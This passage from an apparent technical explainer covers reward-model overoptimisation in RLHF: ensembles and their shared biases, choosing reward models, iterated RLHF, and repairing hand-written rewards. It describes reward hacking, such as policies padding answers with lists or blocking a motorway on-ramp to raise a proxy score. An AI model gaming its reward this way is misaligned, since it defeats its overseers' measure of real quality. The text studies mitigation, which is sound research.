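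Ensembling reward models gave modest gains. On Reddit summaries, best-of-$n$ sampling with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of reward models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model judge also rated the ensembles higher, but by its ratings, reinforcement learning made the responses worse in more cases.

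#### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for response patterns that every reward model encouraged. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer details that could be wrong.

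A small example with invented scores shows why no way of combining the models prevents this:

| Response | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Off-topic answer | 0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Padded list | 1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

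Model 1 alone would give the off-topic answer the highest score. That answer doesn't rank first under any of the three ensemble scores, because the other two models don't share the error. Instead, the padded list ranks first under all three, because every model overrates it by about 1.5.

One can write each reward model's score as $r_i = r^* + b + e_i$, where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is a bias shared by all the models, and $e_i$ is the model's own error. Averaging $k$ models divides the variance of independent errors by $k$ but doesn't change $b$. Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal $b$ either, because $b$ cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty on inputs far from the training data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards such inputs.

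#### Related changes to the reward model

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) extends the worst-case idea from a few trained models to an adversarial choice of reward model, and finds that the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss can act as the regulariser this requires. Eisenstein and colleagues object that worst-case methods of this kind account only for the uncertainty from a limited number of comparisons, so biases from pretraining remain.

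*InfoRM* (2024) trains the reward model to discard information irrelevant to annotators' preferences, which should make it less reliant on accidental correlations. But if annotators favour longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the reward model may keep it. *InfoRM* also provides an indicator that can detect overoptimisation from the reward model's internal representation of the responses.

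Computation is another obstacle, because every member of an ensemble must score each response. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less computation, in which the members share most of their parameters or developers average the parameters of several reward models into one. However, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that members are more likely to make the same errors when they share more parameters.

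### Choosing a reward model

Accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts policy quality poorly, partly because it measures only whether the reward model ranks each pair correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the size of the score differences matters too. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to write, the policy has little to learn from, and both its proxy reward and its true reward rise slowly.

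Suppose a reference policy gives three responses equally often, with true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. Reward model X scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, so it ranks every pair correctly. Reward model Y scores them 0.9, 1 and 0, so it misranks one of the three pairs. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy for X hardly differs from the reference and has an average true reward of 0.67. The ideal policy for Y almost never gives the worst response and averages 0.93.

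Multiplying all of X's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, but it wouldn't help with a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy. A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't capture this.

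Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that Saumya Malik and colleagues released in 2025, predicted the results of selecting responses with best-of-$n$ sampling well. It predicted the results of training with PPO less reliably, and PPO training gave worse results when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

A reward model's accuracy can also fall when the responses change. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models’ Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested reward models on unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses and found them more sensitive to the responses. Reinforcement learning can change the responses even when the prompts stay the same, so a benchmark with new prompts but ordinary responses misses the shift that training causes. LeVine and colleagues also adapted a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs,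 which could show developers when to stop trusting the scores, but not which responses the reward model overrates.

The 25 reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' study had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point for both Reddit summaries and helpfulness. Yet two models with different pretraining picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time, and they disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Developers could therefore test a trained policy by scoring its responses with a second reward model that was pretrained separately. A large gap between its scores and those of the reward model used in training would be a warning, while a small gap could mean either that both models are right or that they share a bias.

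### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

In iterated RLHF, annotators compare responses from the newly trained policy, developers refit the reward model, and training starts again. The new comparisons cover the responses that training has made common. In Gans's example, about 2% of random pairs from the reference policy contain both the good response and the poor one. After heavy optimisation at $\beta = 0.005$, 43% of pairs from the trained policy do, so annotators have many chances to correct the small scoring error that made the poor response so common.

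*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied iterated RLHF in the simulated AlpacaFarm setting. Overoptimisation became milder over successive rounds, but the gains from each round also shrank. Restarting every round from the original policy was most robust but left less room for improvement. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Restarting also guards against the kind of loop that may have spread the goblins.

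Fresh comparisons take human time to collect, and they help only if annotators recognise the error. They don't remove the shared blind spots that Wang and colleagues describe. It is also unclear whether ensembles still add much when annotators keep supplying new comparisons. Coste and colleagues didn't test this, because they kept their reward models fixed during training.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

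For some tasks, a person can write a reward that is right about most behaviour and badly wrong about a few cases. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrects such a reward with preferences instead of learning a new one:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask annotators to compare its runs with runs from a reference policy.
3. Fit a correction $g$ to all the comparisons so far, add it to the original reward, and repeat.

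Let $D^+$ be the pairs that the original reward $\tilde r$ ranks as the annotators do, and $D^-$ the pairs it ranks differently. With $\tau_w$ for the preferred run and $\tau_l$ for the other, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}}(\tilde r + g) + \lambda_1\, \underset{D^+}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_w)^2 + g(\tau_l)^2\big] + \lambda_2\, \underset{D^-}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_w)^2\big]$$

The first term is the usual preference loss. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises changes to the reward where the original reward ranks the two runs as the annotators do. Where the rankings differ, the $\lambda_2$ term penalises raising the reward of the preferred run, so most of the correction comes from lowering the reward of the rejected run.

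In one test task, a traffic simulation, the original reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the trained policy made self-driving cars block a motorway on-ramp so that traffic on the motorway could move fast. Suppose blocking scores 10, ordinary driving 6 and a better way of merging 8, and annotators prefer ordinary driving to blocking. Either raising the score for ordinary driving by 7 or lowering the score for blocking by 7 would fit that preference. However, raising ordinary driving would also put it above the better way of merging, while lowering blocking would leave the better way of merging with the highest score.

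The method was tested on four simulated tasks: traffic, diabetes care, pandemic policy and a small grid. After two corrections, it outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks and every alternative on three, and it matched standard RLHF on traffic. But on the diabetes task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the repair had left some errors that a policy could exploit. The annotators were simulated, and none of the tasks involved a language model.

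### What happens when the preference model is wrong

These methods mainly address a reward model that fits the comparisons poorly or fails on responses outside them. A reward model that fits perfectly can still be wrong if annotators don't choose by the assumed formula. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state task, the fitted reward equals the value that annotators expect from each state. Every member of an ensemble would learn the same values, so there would be no disagreement to penalise. Accuracy on held-out comparisons would be as high as possible, and fresh comparisons would reproduce the error for as long as the annotators' expectations stayed the same.

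A penalty for diverging from the reference policy still limits the damage, because the chi-squared theorem holds whatever makes the proxy differ from the true reward. But $r$ has to be the proxy's correlation with what people actually want. Developers who estimate $r$ from the same choices, using the same wrong formula, may overestimate it and set the penalty too low.

To guard against a wrong preference model, the reward repair experiments use simulated annotators who compare complete runs, on which the partial return and regret models can agree. Where annotators see only short segments, developers have to change the preference model's formula, as methods based on regret or bootstrapped return do, or try to steer annotators towards the assumed formula, for instance through the wording of the question. Nash learning does not use a single score, but it still relies on annotators' choices without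 correcting for false beliefs about what happened.
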